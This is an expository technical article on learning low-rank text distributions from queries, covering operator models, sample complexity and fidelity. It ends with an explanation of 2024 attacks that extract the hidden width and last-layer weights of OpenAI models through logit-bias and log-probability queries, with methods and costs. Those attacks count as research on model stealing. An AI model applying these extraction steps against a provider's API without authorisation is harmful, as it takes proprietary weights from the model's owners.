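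Although the definition mentions only basis histories, the operator works for every history. Multiplying both sides by β(h) gives

Pr[Fₜ₊₁ | Bₜ₊₁] · A(o, t) β(h) = Pr[oFₜ₊₁ | h] = Pr[o | h] · Pr[Fₜ₊₁ | ho].

Dividing by Pr[o | h], when it is not zero, shows that

β(ho) = A(o, t) β(h) / Pr[o | h]

is a valid list of coefficients for the longer history. The learner can now generate text. It combines the next-token probabilities of the basis histories according to β(h), draws a token, updates the coefficients and repeats.

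The same operators without the division give the probability of a whole text. Let B₀ contain only the empty history and let B_T contain any one complete text, which has only the empty future, with probability 1. Multiplying this 1 by the operator for the last token gives the probabilities of that token after each history in the preceding basis. Multiplying by the operator for the token before it gives the probabilities of the last two tokens together, and so on. After T steps the result is

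Pr[x₁x₂…x_T] = A(x_T, T−1) · … · A(x₂, 1) · A(x₁, 0).

The leftmost factor is a row and the rightmost a column, so the product is a single number.

For a rank-2 model that generates 20 symbols from an alphabet of two, the operators have at most 160 entries in total, whereas a table of all texts would have 1,048,576. The operators are exponentially smaller than the table, but they can still be enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, texts of 1,000 tokens and rank 1,000, they could have 10¹⁴ entries.

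The spectral method of Hsu, Kakade and Zhang is a special case. Under their rank conditions, histories of length one are enough to form a basis, so the statistics of three consecutive symbols determine the operators. Models that fail those conditions need longer basis histories.

### Jaeger's observable operator models

Kakade and colleagues credit this representation to Jaeger's *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (2000). Like an HMM, Jaeger's model multiplies one matrix per symbol, but the matrices may have negative entries. The entries of the starting vector must still add up to 1, as must each column of the sum of the matrices, and no sequence may have a negative probability. This last condition covers infinitely many sequences, and Jaeger concedes that it is useless for deciding whether given matrices form a valid model.

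Jaeger's model is called an "observable operator" model because it treats each symbol as an operator that updates the observer's predictions about the future, whereas in an HMM a hidden state moves and emits a symbol. The update is linear apart from the rescaling by Pr[o | h]. Jaeger calls the smallest number of coordinates needed for this update the dimension of the process, which corresponds to what Kakade and colleagues call rank.

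Allowing negative entries makes the class of models larger. Jaeger's example is a "probability clock", a process of dimension 3 with symbols a and b. Each b resets the process, and each a rotates part of its internal vector by one radian, so the probability of another a is 0.31 after two a's, 0.79 after five and 0.33 after eight. The rotation never returns to an earlier position because one radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn. Jaeger proves that no HMM with finitely many states generates this process. For texts of a fixed length, however, an HMM with enough states can imitate it.

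### Learning from a wrong prediction

The operator equation has one row for every possible future, which is far too many to write down. The learner only needs a set Λₜ of test futures that is large enough to tell the basis histories apart. Kakade and colleagues build up the histories and tests together in what they call Algorithm 1:

1. For each length t, start with one history, a string of t zeros, and one test future, a single bit that has nonzero probability after that history.
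2. Use exact probability queries to fill in the small tables Pr[Λₜ₊₁ | Bₜ₊₁] and Pr[oΛₜ₊₁ | Bₜ], and solve for operators that fit them.
3. Sample many texts of each length from the model. For each text x and each test future λ at that length, compare the probability of xλ according to the operators with the true probability.
4. If any prediction is wrong, use that text to find one new history and one new test future for some length, add them, and return to step 2. If every prediction is right, output the operators.

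Sampling replaces the equivalence queries in L*.

To turn a wrong prediction into a new history and test, the learner checks successively longer prefixes of the mispredicted text until the predictions first go wrong. The prediction for the empty prefix is right by construction, so there is a last correct prefix before the first error, of length τ. These τ tokens become the new history. The new test is the next token followed by an existing test on which the prediction failed.

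The two-state HMM from the earlier example, whose states persist with probability 0.9 and emit their preferred symbol with probability 0.8, shows the loop at work. Let T = 4 and let a and b stand for 0 and 1. The learner starts with the histories a, aa and aaa, and with a as the only test at each length. This amounts to assuming that all histories of the same length have proportional futures. Suppose that the learner samples bb. For b followed by the test a, the operators give 0.178, which is correct. For bb followed by a, they give 0.045, but the true probability is 0.096. So τ is 1, and the learner adds the history b and the test ba at length one:

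| Test future | after a | after b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.644 | 0.356 |
| ba | 0.164 | 0.192 |

At length two the learner still has only one history. If it next samples bbb, the operators give bbba a probability of 0.022 instead of 0.064, so the learner adds the history bb and the test ba at length two. If it then samples bbbb, the operators give that string 0.025 instead of 0.162, so the learner adds the history bbb and the test b at length three, after which every prediction is correct.

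### Why the additions must stop

Each addition raises the rank of one of the tables Pr[Λₜ | Bₜ] by exactly one. To see why, let h be the new history, which has length τ, and let λ′ be the new test. Multiplying the operators for the tokens of h and dividing by Pr[h] gives a list of coefficients v. Since the predictions were right at length τ,

Pr[Λ_τ | h] = Pr[Λ_τ | B_τ] · v.

On the old tests, then, the new column is a combination of the old columns. The learner fitted the next operator to reproduce the probabilities of λ′ after every old basis history. Its prediction for λ′ after h is therefore Pr[λ′ | B_τ] · v, and this was the prediction that failed:

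Pr[λ′ | h] ≠ Pr[λ′ | B_τ] · v.

Now add the new row and column to the table, and subtract from the new column the combination of old columns given by v. This does not change the determinant. The new column becomes zero on every old test and equals the prediction error on λ′. Hence

new determinant = old determinant × (Pr[λ′ | h] − Pr[λ′ | B_τ] · v).

The old table was invertible and the error is not zero, so the new determinant is not zero. The table has gained one row and one column, and its rank has risen by one. In the example, the old determinant at length one was 0.644 and the prediction error for ba after b was 0.102. Their product is 0.0657, the determinant of the table above. Kakade and colleagues prove this by contradiction, since the prediction could not have failed if the new row depended linearly on the old ones.

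Each table is part of the full matrix of futures given histories, so its rank cannot exceed r. Kakade and colleagues conclude that the learner makes at most rT additions. The actual limit is slightly lower, at (r − 1)(T − 1), because every table starts with rank 1 and the tables for lengths 0 and T never grow. In the example this limit is 3, and the run above made 3 additions.

This argument has precedents in the study of weighted automata (also called multiplicity automata), which attach a number to each transition and so compute a number for every string instead of a yes or no. In *Learning functions represented as multiplicity automata*, Beimel, Bergadano and colleagues start from a theorem relating the size of the smallest such automaton to the rank of its Hankel matrix, a table with a row for each prefix, a column for each suffix and the value of the combined string in each cell. According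 to *Learning Weighted Automata*, Bergadano and colleagues had already extended Angluin's result to weighted automata over any field. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) also bounds the number of rounds by showing that every counterexample raises a rank by one. Kakade and colleagues adapt the idea to probability distributions, using random samples instead of a teacher who knows whether the guess is right.

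### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of the paper covers any distribution of rank r over texts of T bits. Given an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, Algorithm 1 runs in time polynomial in r, T, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a compact description of a distribution within total variation distance ε of the original.

The rank argument shows only that the algorithm stops. The accuracy guarantee comes from the samples in step 3. If the operators were wrong on more than a small fraction of the texts the model generates, a large enough sample would almost certainly include one of those texts. Operators that pass this test may still give some rare texts a negative probability, or probabilities that do not add up to 1. The learner therefore uses the operators to estimate the probability of one of the two possible next bits, clips the estimate to between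 0 and 1 if necessary, and gives the remaining probability to the other bit.

Small errors in next-token probabilities then add up over the text but do not multiply. Each position contributes its own average error, and the errors from earlier positions do not grow because the probabilities of the next token always sum to 1. If the operators are wrong on at most a fraction q of the texts at each length, the final distance is at most 2T(T + 1)q. To copy texts of 100 bits within a distance of 0.01, the learner must rule out errors on more than about one text in two million. Kakade and colleagues put the total number of samples and queries on the order of

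r · T⁵ · log(Tr/δ) / ε².

Doubling the length of the text multiplies this by at least 32.

Kakade and colleagues restrict the theorem to two symbols for simplicity, but a learner could handle 100,000 tokens by writing each one as 17 bits. The rank might rise in the middle of a token, because the learner has to store the bits so far. After j bits there are at most 2ʲ partial tokens and at most 2¹⁷⁻ʲ ways to complete each one. Each partial token and each completion contributes at most r dimensions, so the rank rises by at most a factor of the smaller count, which is never more than 256. The algorithm remains polynomial in the size of the vocabulary.

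The need for exact probabilities is a much bigger limitation. Step 3 treats any difference between two numbers, however small, as a counterexample. If an API rounded its answers, the rounding errors could look like new dimensions, and the limit on the number of additions would no longer hold. Kakade and colleagues describe the theorem as an "insightful warmup" for the harder problem of learning from samples. Golowich and colleagues use a similar structure in their 2025 algorithm for logit queries, which also relies on basis histories and adds a test future whenever a check fails.

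### Predicting what follows ab

In the example, the learner ended up with the basis histories aa and bb at length two. It can now compute what follows ab. The operator that appends b to a history of length one is

A(b, 1) = [ 0.142  0 ; 0.214  0.644 ].

The history a is a basis history at length one, so its coefficients are 1 for a and 0 for b. Multiplying them by the operator gives 0.142 and 0.214, and dividing by Pr[b | a] = 0.356 gives 0.40 and 0.60. Every prediction after ab is therefore about 0.40 times the prediction after aa plus 0.60 times the prediction after bb.

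The future aa has probability 0.503 after aa and 0.141 after bb, so

Pr[aa | ab] ≈ 0.40 × 0.503 + 0.60 × 0.141 ≈ 0.286.

This agrees with the value from the HMM's own parameters, which the learner never saw.

The method also works for aba, which is neither a basis history nor a basis history with one more token. The operator that appends a to a history of length two is [ 0.701  0.130 ; 0  0.169 ]. Applying it to the coefficients for ab gives 0.358 and 0.101, which add up to 0.460, the value of Pr[a | ab]. Dividing both by this sum gives the coefficients for aba, 0.78 on aaa and 0.22 on bbb. The probability of a is 0.717 after aaa and 0.283 after bbb, so the copy predicts another a after aba with probability 0.62, which is again correct.

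### A description of the model, but not its parameters

In the coordinates of the hidden states, the original HMM's operator for b is

[ 0.18  0.08 ; 0.02  0.72 ].

For example, the entry 0.18 = 0.2 × 0.9 is the probability that the HMM emits b from state 1 and then stays in state 1. The HMM uses this matrix at every position. The learner's operator for b is different and changes with position. From length two to length three, it is [ 0.169  0 ; 0.130  0.701 ].

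Both descriptions give the same probabilities because they differ only in their coordinates. Let M₁ be the matrix whose columns are the probabilities of the two hidden states after the basis histories a and b, and let M₂ be the same for aa and bb. Then

A(b, 1) = M₂⁻¹ · [ 0.18  0.08 ; 0.02  0.72 ] · M₁.

These matrices cancel in a product of operators, as G does in the spectral method. Jaeger proves that two models of the smallest possible dimension generate the same process if and only if one becomes the other under an invertible change of coordinates that preserves the sum of a vector's components.

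The learner's coordinates depend on which counterexamples it happened to find. If it had added ab instead of bb at length two, its operator for b would have been

A(b, 1) = [ 0  −0.428 ; 0.356  1.072 ].

No HMM could have −0.428 or 1.072 as a probability, but this operator leads to exactly the same predictions.

The copy may not even reveal how many hidden states the original has. For example, the 4T-state HMM for noisy parity yields operators no larger than 2 by 2. More generally, once the learner has chosen its histories and tests, the equations for the operators have exactly one solution, which depends only on the model's output probabilities. An HMM and a transformer with the same output distribution would therefore yield identical operators.

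## 2023: learning from samples alone, and the fidelity condition

If an API returns only text, the learner must use conditional queries, each of which returns one random future for a chosen history. Kakade and colleagues treat this as their main setting and give a second algorithm for it. The algorithm still represents the model by basis histories and operators, but estimates the operators from samples.

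This causes two problems. The equations for the operators can be so sensitive that small errors ruin the solution. The remaining errors pass through one operator after another as the text grows, and can compound. Kakade and colleagues solve both problems for models that meet a condition they call fidelity.

### Equations that fade as the text gets longer

The operator A(o, t) for a token o solves

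Pr[Fₜ₊₁ | Bₜ₊₁] · A(o, t) = Pr[oFₜ₊₁ | Bₜ],

which has one row for every possible future. Long futures are individually very improbable, so the entries of these matrices are tiny, and their singular values can be tiny too.

In noisy parity, for example, the predictions depend only on the running parity, so the matrix has just two distinct columns. If m bits are still to come, including the noisy parity bit at the end, half of the 2ᵐ futures in each column have probability (1 − α)/2ᵐ⁻¹ and the other half have α/2ᵐ⁻¹. With one basis history for each parity, the singular values are 2^(−(m−1)/2) and (1 − 2α) times that number. For α = 0.25 and m = 51, they are about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the learner would need even smaller measurement errors to tell the two parities apart.

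The exact-probability algorithm avoided the huge matrix by using a few test futures. That doesn't help here, because in noisy parity every useful test future must include the last bit, and with 51 bits remaining, each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

### Scoring futures instead of counting them

The remedy is to compare each future's probability with a typical value for that future. Let d(f) be the average of Pr[f | b] over the n basis histories b at a given length, and let D be the diagonal matrix of these averages. Kakade and colleagues multiply both sides of the operator equation by Pr[F | B]ᵀD⁻¹, where F and B are the futures and basis histories at length t + 1. The matrix on the left becomes

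C = Pr[F | B]ᵀ D⁻¹ Pr[F | B],

with only one row and one column per basis history. Its entry for basis histories b and b′ is

C(b, b′) = Σ_f Pr[f | b] · Pr[f | b′] / d(f).

This sum has exponentially many terms, but the learner can estimate it by sampling. If each future f has the score Pr[f | b]/d(f), then C(b, b′) is the average score of a random future drawn after b′. No score can exceed n, because d(f) is the average of n probabilities, one of which is Pr[f | b].

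In the two-state HMM from the earlier sections, with basis histories aa and bb, the scores for aa are 1.56 for the future aa, 1.11 for ab, 0.89 for ba and 0.44 for bb. They average 1.208 over futures drawn after aa and 0.792 over futures drawn after bb. By symmetry,

C = [ 1.208  0.792 ; 0.792  1.208 ].

To find the coefficients for the history ab, the learner samples futures after ab and averages both sets of scores. The averages are 0.958 for aa and 1.042 for bb, and solving the two equations gives the coefficients 0.40 and 0.60, as before. The eigenvalues of C are 2 and 0.417, and the smaller one determines how sensitive the solution is to errors in the averages. If one average is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, each coefficient is off by 0.01/0.417 = 0.024.

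In noisy parity with α = 0.25, a future scores 1.5 for a given history if its last bit is the more likely one given that history and the bits in between, and 0.5 otherwise. The other bits affect the score only through the parity. The eigenvalues of C are 2 and 0.5 regardless of how many bits remain, so the exponential shrinkage disappears.

### Rare futures

To compute the scores, the learner still has to estimate the probabilities in them, which it does one token at a time. To estimate Pr[f | b], it submits b followed by the first few tokens of f and counts how often the next token of f appears. It repeats this for each token of f and multiplies the resulting frequencies. A score is a ratio, so these estimates need a small relative error. If each of 100 factors is off by 0.1%, the product can be off by about 10%.

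Estimating an improbable token's probability with a small relative error takes many samples. For a token with probability 0.01, it takes about 100 million samples to bring the standard error down to 0.1% of that value. In that many samples, the learner would probably never see a token with probability one in a billion.

Kakade and colleagues therefore discard such futures. If any next-token estimate along a future from a basis history falls below a threshold, the learner sets that future's probability to zero for that history. This is safe because the discarded futures have little total probability. If every discarded future contains a token of probability below some level a, then each position contributes at most V · a, where V is the vocabulary size, and a text of length T contributes at most V · T · a. For two symbols and 100 positions, a = 10⁻⁵ keeps the total below 0.2%. For 100,000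 tokens and 1,000 positions, keeping it below 1% requires a = 10⁻¹⁰.

### What fidelity measures

The method works well if the nonzero eigenvalues of C are not too small. Fidelity is a property of the model that measures whether the learner can find basis histories that satisfy this condition.

The fidelity condition uses a larger version of the table of average scores, with a row and a column for every history of length t. Each entry is the average score for two histories h and h′ times the square root of Pr[h] · Pr[h′], so rare histories count for little. The nonzero eigenvalues of this table show how much the predictions vary in each direction over the histories that the model typically generates. High fidelity means that a small basis exists for which none of these eigenvalues is close to zero.

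In symbols, a model has fidelity Δ if there are bases Bₜ with at most 1/Δ histories each such that, for every length t,

σ₊( Sₜ^½ · Pr[Fₜ | Hₜ]ᵀ · Dₜ⁻¹ · Pr[Fₜ | Hₜ] · Sₜ^½ ) ≥ Δ.

Here Hₜ is the set of all histories of length t, Sₜ is the diagonal matrix of their probabilities, Dₜ contains the averages over Bₜ, and σ₊ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The definition requires such bases to exist, but the learner does not need to know them.

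For texts of four symbols from the two-state HMM, the bases {a, b}, {aa, bb} and {aaa, bbb} give smallest nonzero eigenvalues of 0.116, 0.137 and 0.116. The fidelity is therefore at least 0.116.

Fidelity can be low for two reasons. The first is that a direction appears only after rare histories. Suppose a model writes 50 fair coin flips and then keeps flipping, unless the first 50 bits match a secret password, in which case every later bit is 1. An HMM with a modest number of states can do this, and its rank is 2. Any basis at length 50 must include the password, which the model writes with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the fidelity is at most 2⁻²⁵. This bound halves with every two bits added to the password.

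The other reason is that common histories may lead to almost identical futures. For example, the two-state HMM with emission probabilities of 0.51 instead of 0.8 is nearly indistinguishable from a fair coin, so its fidelity is tiny.

### Theorem 2 and its price

Theorem 2 gives the same guarantee as Theorem 1, with error tolerance ε and failure probability δ, but requires only conditional queries. It covers any model of rank r and fidelity Δ over texts of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V. Algorithm 2 runs in time polynomial in r, T, V, 1/Δ, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

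The polynomial is enormous. Apart from logarithmic factors, Kakade and colleagues bound the number of queries by

r³ · V⁹ · T¹¹ / (ε⁶ · Δ¹¹⁹).

For noisy parity with α = 0.25, the fidelity is provably at least 1/8, so the last factor alone is 8¹¹⁹, or more than 10¹⁰⁷. The tailored attack on 100 coin flips needed 7,400 queries. The bound is an upper limit, so the algorithm might succeed with far fewer queries, but the theorem doesn't give a practical way to steal a model. It does show that the number of queries need not grow exponentially with the text length when the fidelity is reasonable.

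### Algorithm 2

The algorithm processes the lengths from 0 to T in order. At each length t it does the following:

1. Sample n histories of length t from the model and use all of them as the basis Bₜ.
2. Estimate the table C for this basis. For every history b in the previous basis and every token o, also estimate q(bo), the list of average scores after the history bo.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of C and keep those whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold.
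4. For each bo, find coefficients β(bo) by ridge regression, which means choosing the list z that minimises ‖Cz − q(bo)‖² + λ‖z‖².
5. Multiply each β(bo) by an estimate of Pr[o | b] and use the results as the columns of the operator for o. Then project the operator, on both sides, onto the eigenvectors kept at the two neighbouring lengths.

Step 1 is simpler than the search for counterexamples in the exact-probability algorithm. It works because high fidelity guarantees that every direction shows up in typical histories. The average over a large enough random sample is then close to the average over all histories, so directions that are strong in the full table are also strong in the sample. The proof uses on the order of Δ⁻⁸ histories, up to a logarithmic factor. For a model with a fidelity of 1/8 whose predictions all lie in a two-dimensional space, that is about 17 million histories.

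A basis this large is highly redundant, which helps keep the coefficients small. If a history would need a coefficient of 1 on one basis history, and the sample contains 100 histories with the same predictions, the learner can put 0.01 on each, reducing the sum of squared coefficients from 1 to 0.01. The λ term in the ridge regression favours small coefficients and stops noise from producing large ones that nearly cancel.

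Redundancy also creates directions in which the coefficients can change without changing any prediction. If the basis is aa, ab and bb, one such change adds 0.40 to the coefficient of aa, subtracts 1 from that of ab and adds 0.60 to that of bb. In exact arithmetic, C has an eigenvalue of zero in this direction, but in an estimated table the eigenvalue will differ slightly from zero. An error in this direction is harmless at first, but the next estimated operator could turn it into an error in the predictions. The projection in step 5 removes most of it.

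### Following the error through the text

The second problem remains even when the operators are estimated accurately. The copy's probability for a text is a product of T estimated operators, and the total variation distance sums the errors of these products over all possible texts.

The usual way to compare two products fails here for two reasons. That method replaces one factor at a time and bounds every matrix by its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. First, the norm of an operator can exceed 1, and a norm of 1.1 at each step lets an error grow almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps. Second, the sum has exponentially many terms. With two symbols and 100 positions there are about 10³⁰ texts, so bounding the error on each one by ε gives no useful bound on the total.

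Hsu and colleagues could avoid amplifying errors for full-rank HMMs. In the coordinates of the hidden states, a product of true operators gives the joint probabilities of the text so far and the current state. These probabilities are never negative and sum to 1 over all texts and states, so they can't amplify an error. A general low-rank model has no hidden states to provide such coordinates, and its coefficients can be negative.

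Kakade and colleagues instead write the error itself as a combination of the coefficient lists β(h) of real histories, plus a part in the directions that change no prediction. They then track the combination's total weight, which is the sum of the absolute values of its multipliers. The true operator for o turns β(h) into Pr[o | h] · β(ho). Since the probabilities Pr[o | h] add up to 1 over all tokens, the weight splits between the possible continuations without growing. In the two-state HMM, an error of weight 0.01 on the history aa becomes 0.00701 on aaa and 0.00299 on aab. The true operators also send the directions that change no prediction to zero.

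The only growth comes from errors in the estimated operators. Suppose that each of them, applied to a vector of length 1, adds at most ε of weight on real histories and at most ε in the meaningless directions. Let f(t) and g(t) be upper bounds on the two kinds of weight, summed over all texts of length t. Both start at zero, and they satisfy

f(t) = Vε + (1 + Vε) · f(t − 1) + Vε · g(t − 1)

g(t) = Vε + Vε · f(t − 1) + Vε · g(t − 1).

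If ε is at most 1/(12VT), then f(T) is at most 3VTε, and the final total variation distance is at most 2VTε. This bound grows in proportion to the length of the text, not exponentially. For two symbols, 100 positions and ε = 10⁻⁵, the distance is at most 0.004.

The proof needs fidelity only at this step, where the operators must be accurate in every direction that affects predictions. When the learner solves for the coefficients, an error in the average scores can grow by a factor of one over the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of C, so a very weak direction would require an infeasible number of samples.

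### Models with good fidelity

Kakade and colleagues show that their condition covers noisy parity, the full-rank HMMs of Hsu and colleagues, and a class of overcomplete HMMs, which have more hidden states than output symbols. *Learning Overcomplete HMMs* (Sharan, Liang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that writes documents one character at a time. It has few characters to choose from but needs many states to keep track of grammar and meaning.

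| Model | Basis histories per length | Fidelity at least |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy parity with noise rate α | 2 | (1 − 2α)²/2 |
| Full-rank HMM | at most one per symbol | σ(P₂₁)² |
| Overcomplete HMM with S states, under the conditions below | proportional to S | one over a polynomial in S |

No known efficient algorithm can learn noisy parity from samples alone, yet the fidelity of noisy parity does not depend on the length of the text or on which positions are secret.

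For full-rank HMMs, the singular value σ(P₂₁) also appears in the spectral method's sample bound. In the two-state example, its square gives a cautious bound of 0.021, compared with the 0.116 found directly. With emission probabilities of 0.51, this squared value falls to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸.

In the overcomplete case, a single symbol gives little information about the hidden state, so the learner has to look at short strings. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a model that moves in order around a ring of hidden states, each of which emits a fixed, randomly chosen label of 0 or 1. With 1,000 states, a window of about 20 symbols is very likely to identify the position in the ring. The general conditions are that the model visits every state reasonably often, and that windows of logarithmic length, both forwards and backwards in time, distinguish all the hidden states without extreme sensitivity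 to error.

These conditions exclude some models that look easy to learn. Sharan and colleagues prove that if the hidden state moves at random over a densely connected network and the alphabet is small, a polynomial number of samples is usually not enough to recover the parameters, even approximately. Their result is about recovering parameters from passive samples, so it does not rule out copying such a model's behaviour through queries.

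### Why not drop the weak directions?

Kakade and colleagues note that some HMMs have exponentially small fidelity, and Liu and Moitra later described high fidelity as holding only in restricted cases. But a model with low fidelity isn't necessarily hard to copy. The password model is easy to copy because a sequence of fair coin flips is within 2⁻⁵⁰ of it in total variation distance. The HMM with emission probabilities of 0.51 is also close to a fair coin over short texts. The probabilities of its opening pairs differ from 1/4 by only 0.00008. In both cases, the learner could ignore the weak direction and output a model of rank 1.

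Kakade and colleagues give another variant of L* that finds a basis without assuming fidelity, so this step is not the obstacle either. The learner samples histories and checks whether combinations of the current basis, with coefficients of moderate size, approximate the model's predictions after each history. If a history fails the check, the learner adds it to the basis. Each addition must point in a noticeably new direction, which can happen only a polynomial number of times in an r-dimensional space. The resulting basis works for nearly all histories the model would generate. The proof assumes that every possible next token has at least some fixed probability, but Kakade and colleagues believe that their treatment of rare futures would remove this assumption.

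Dropping directions might undermine the error analysis, which compares the estimated operators with those of a true low-rank model, whose probabilities add up to 1 at every step. The matrices for neighbouring lengths share their entries, up to scaling, so dropping a direction at one length affects the next. After the learner has done this at many lengths, the remaining numbers might not be close to the predictions of any low-rank model, which would leave the analysis with nothing to compare the copy with. For an HMM, the corresponding question is whether a model with fewer states can approximate one that has some nearly redundant states. Kakade and colleagues did not know the answer for low-rank models, and they called this the key challenge.

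They therefore left open whether an efficient algorithm can learn every low-rank model, whatever its fidelity, from conditional samples. They suspected the answer was yes, and Liu and Moitra proved it in November 2024.

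## March 2024: recovering the last layer of production models

While theorists were working out how to copy a model's behaviour, two other groups used low rank to learn about the weights of commercial models. In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues published an attack that recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently used nearly the same method to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI has since deprecated ada and babbage and changed its API so that the cheapest version of the attack no longer works.

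### Why logit vectors fill so few dimensions

A transformer computes its logits as Wg, where g is a hidden vector of length h and W has one row per token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than h. In LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 and there are 32,000 tokens. The logits have one entry per token, but they always lie in a subspace of at most h dimensions.

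Suppose an attacker sends n prompts and writes the resulting logit vectors as the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix whose columns are the corresponding hidden vectors, then

Q = W H.

Since W has only h columns, the rank of Q is at most h, no matter how many prompts the attacker sends. The rank is exactly h if W has rank h and the prompts produce hidden vectors that span all h dimensions.

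A toy model with five tokens and a hidden width of 2 shows this:

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, g = (1, 1) | Logit for prompt 2, g = (1, 0) | Logit for prompt 3, g = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| E | (−2, −2) | −4 | −2 | −2 |

The attacker sees the logits but not W or g. The logits for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2, and the singular values of the matrix formed by the three logit columns are 6.27, 1.63 and 0. The number of nonzero singular values, two, is the hidden width, and it would stay at two with more prompts.

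Yang and colleagues formalised this restriction, known as the softmax bottleneck, in 2018, long before anyone used it in an attack. Unlike the low rank in Kakade and colleagues' theorems, the bottleneck concerns only the next token, but it holds exactly for any model with this kind of last layer.

### From the singular values to the weights

The singular value decomposition also gives the attacker most of the information in W. It writes Q as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1. If the attacker keeps only the h nonzero singular values and multiplies both sides by V, the result is

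UΣ = QV = W(HV).

The attacker can compute the left-hand side. On the right, HV is an h-by-h matrix, which Carlini and colleagues call G. So the attacker has WG, the last layer up to an unknown invertible matrix.

In the toy model, the attacker could even skip the decomposition and use the logits for prompts 1 and 2 as the two columns of the stolen matrix. Its rows are then (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 0), (−1, −1) and (−4, −2). They equal the rows of W multiplied by

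G = [ 1  1 ; 1  0 ].

With noisy data, the decomposition is more accurate because it combines all the prompts.

The stolen matrix preserves every linear relation between tokens. In both matrices, the row for B is half the row for A plus the row for C, and the row for E is −2 times the row for B. But lengths and angles can change. The rows for A and C are perpendicular in W but meet at 45 degrees in the stolen matrix.

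These relations let the attacker calculate the remaining logits from a few known ones. If a new prompt gives A a logit of −2 and C a logit of 3, then B must have 2, D must have 1 and E must have −4. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, once the attacker has a basis, this reduces the calls needed for a full output from at least 20,000 to about 800. Their estimate is for an API that shows five tokens at a time and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

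### Log-probabilities add at most one dimension

Commercial APIs report log-probabilities, not logits. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a number c, the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. This number depends on the prompt but is the same for every token, so the vector of log-probabilities is

Wg − c·(1, 1, …, 1).

Every vector of log-probabilities is a linear combination of the h columns of W and the all-ones vector, so these vectors span at most h + 1 dimensions.

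In the toy model, c is 2.88, 2.45 and 2.02 for the three prompts. Each log-probability for prompt 3 is now 1.59 lower than the difference between the other two columns, instead of equal to it. The third singular value rises from 0 to 1.12, but a fourth prompt could not add another dimension.

Mean-centring each column cancels c and removes the extra dimension. In the toy model, each column of W sums to zero, so mean-centring returns the original logits. For other models, the attack recovers a mean-centred W.

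### Getting full vectors from partial replies

Before March 2024, OpenAI's API showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which changed the reported log-probabilities. A large bias could bring an unlikely token into the top five. All the tokens in one reply share the same constant c, so the difference between two log-probabilities is the difference between their logits plus the known bias. Repeating this over the vocabulary gave the full logit vector, up to an additive constant. Carlini and colleagues' most precise version learned four logits per query, to about 23 bits of precision.

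If an API allows a bias but reports no log-probabilities, the attacker sees only the top-scoring token. The bias needed to change that token still reveals how far apart the logits are. Carlini and colleagues' best method for this case took 3.7 queries per logit for an accuracy of 18 bits, roughly fifteen times as many queries as before. The number probably can't fall much further, because a reply naming only one token carries little information. Assuming independent, uniformly distributed logits, they calculate that the method is within a factor of two of the minimum number of queries.

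### Results on open and closed models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the attack on open models, where they could compare the results with the true weights. They found the correct widths for LLaMA 7B (4,096) and LLaMA 65B (8,192), and were off by one for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. For GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of 768 because it measures the width a model uses, which can be smaller than the width its designers chose. This model uses only 757 directions in the default 16-bit arithmetic. All 768 appear in 64-bit arithmetic, but the last dozen or so have very small singular values.

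To check the weights, the researchers found the h-by-h matrix that brings the stolen layer closest to the true one and measured the remaining error. For LLaMA 7B, a wrong layer would not fit even though the matrix has h² adjustable entries, because each column of W gives 32,000 equations for only 4,096 unknowns. The root-mean-square errors for the six open models ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for randomly initialised weights.

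They then attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

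Recovering the full last layers of ada and babbage cost less than $20 in total. Finding only the width h costs less because the attacker needs logits for slightly more than h tokens per prompt instead of the whole vocabulary.

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights matched the real ones with an error of at most 0.0007 after alignment. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the last layers of the other three models, to keep those weights secure. At OpenAI's request, they also did not publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models.

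Finlayson and colleagues did publish a less certain estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 for less than $1,000, and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs can only add dimensions. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. This is possible, but the power-of-two argument is weak, because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

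A model's width helps estimate its total size. *inferring the model dimension of api protected llms*, a LessWrong post, estimates the number of parameters as roughly ten times the number of layers times the square of the width. A model with a width of 4,096 and, say, 32 layers would have about 5.4 billion parameters. However, the attack does not reveal the number of layers. The rule also fails for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and can be much larger than their width suggests.

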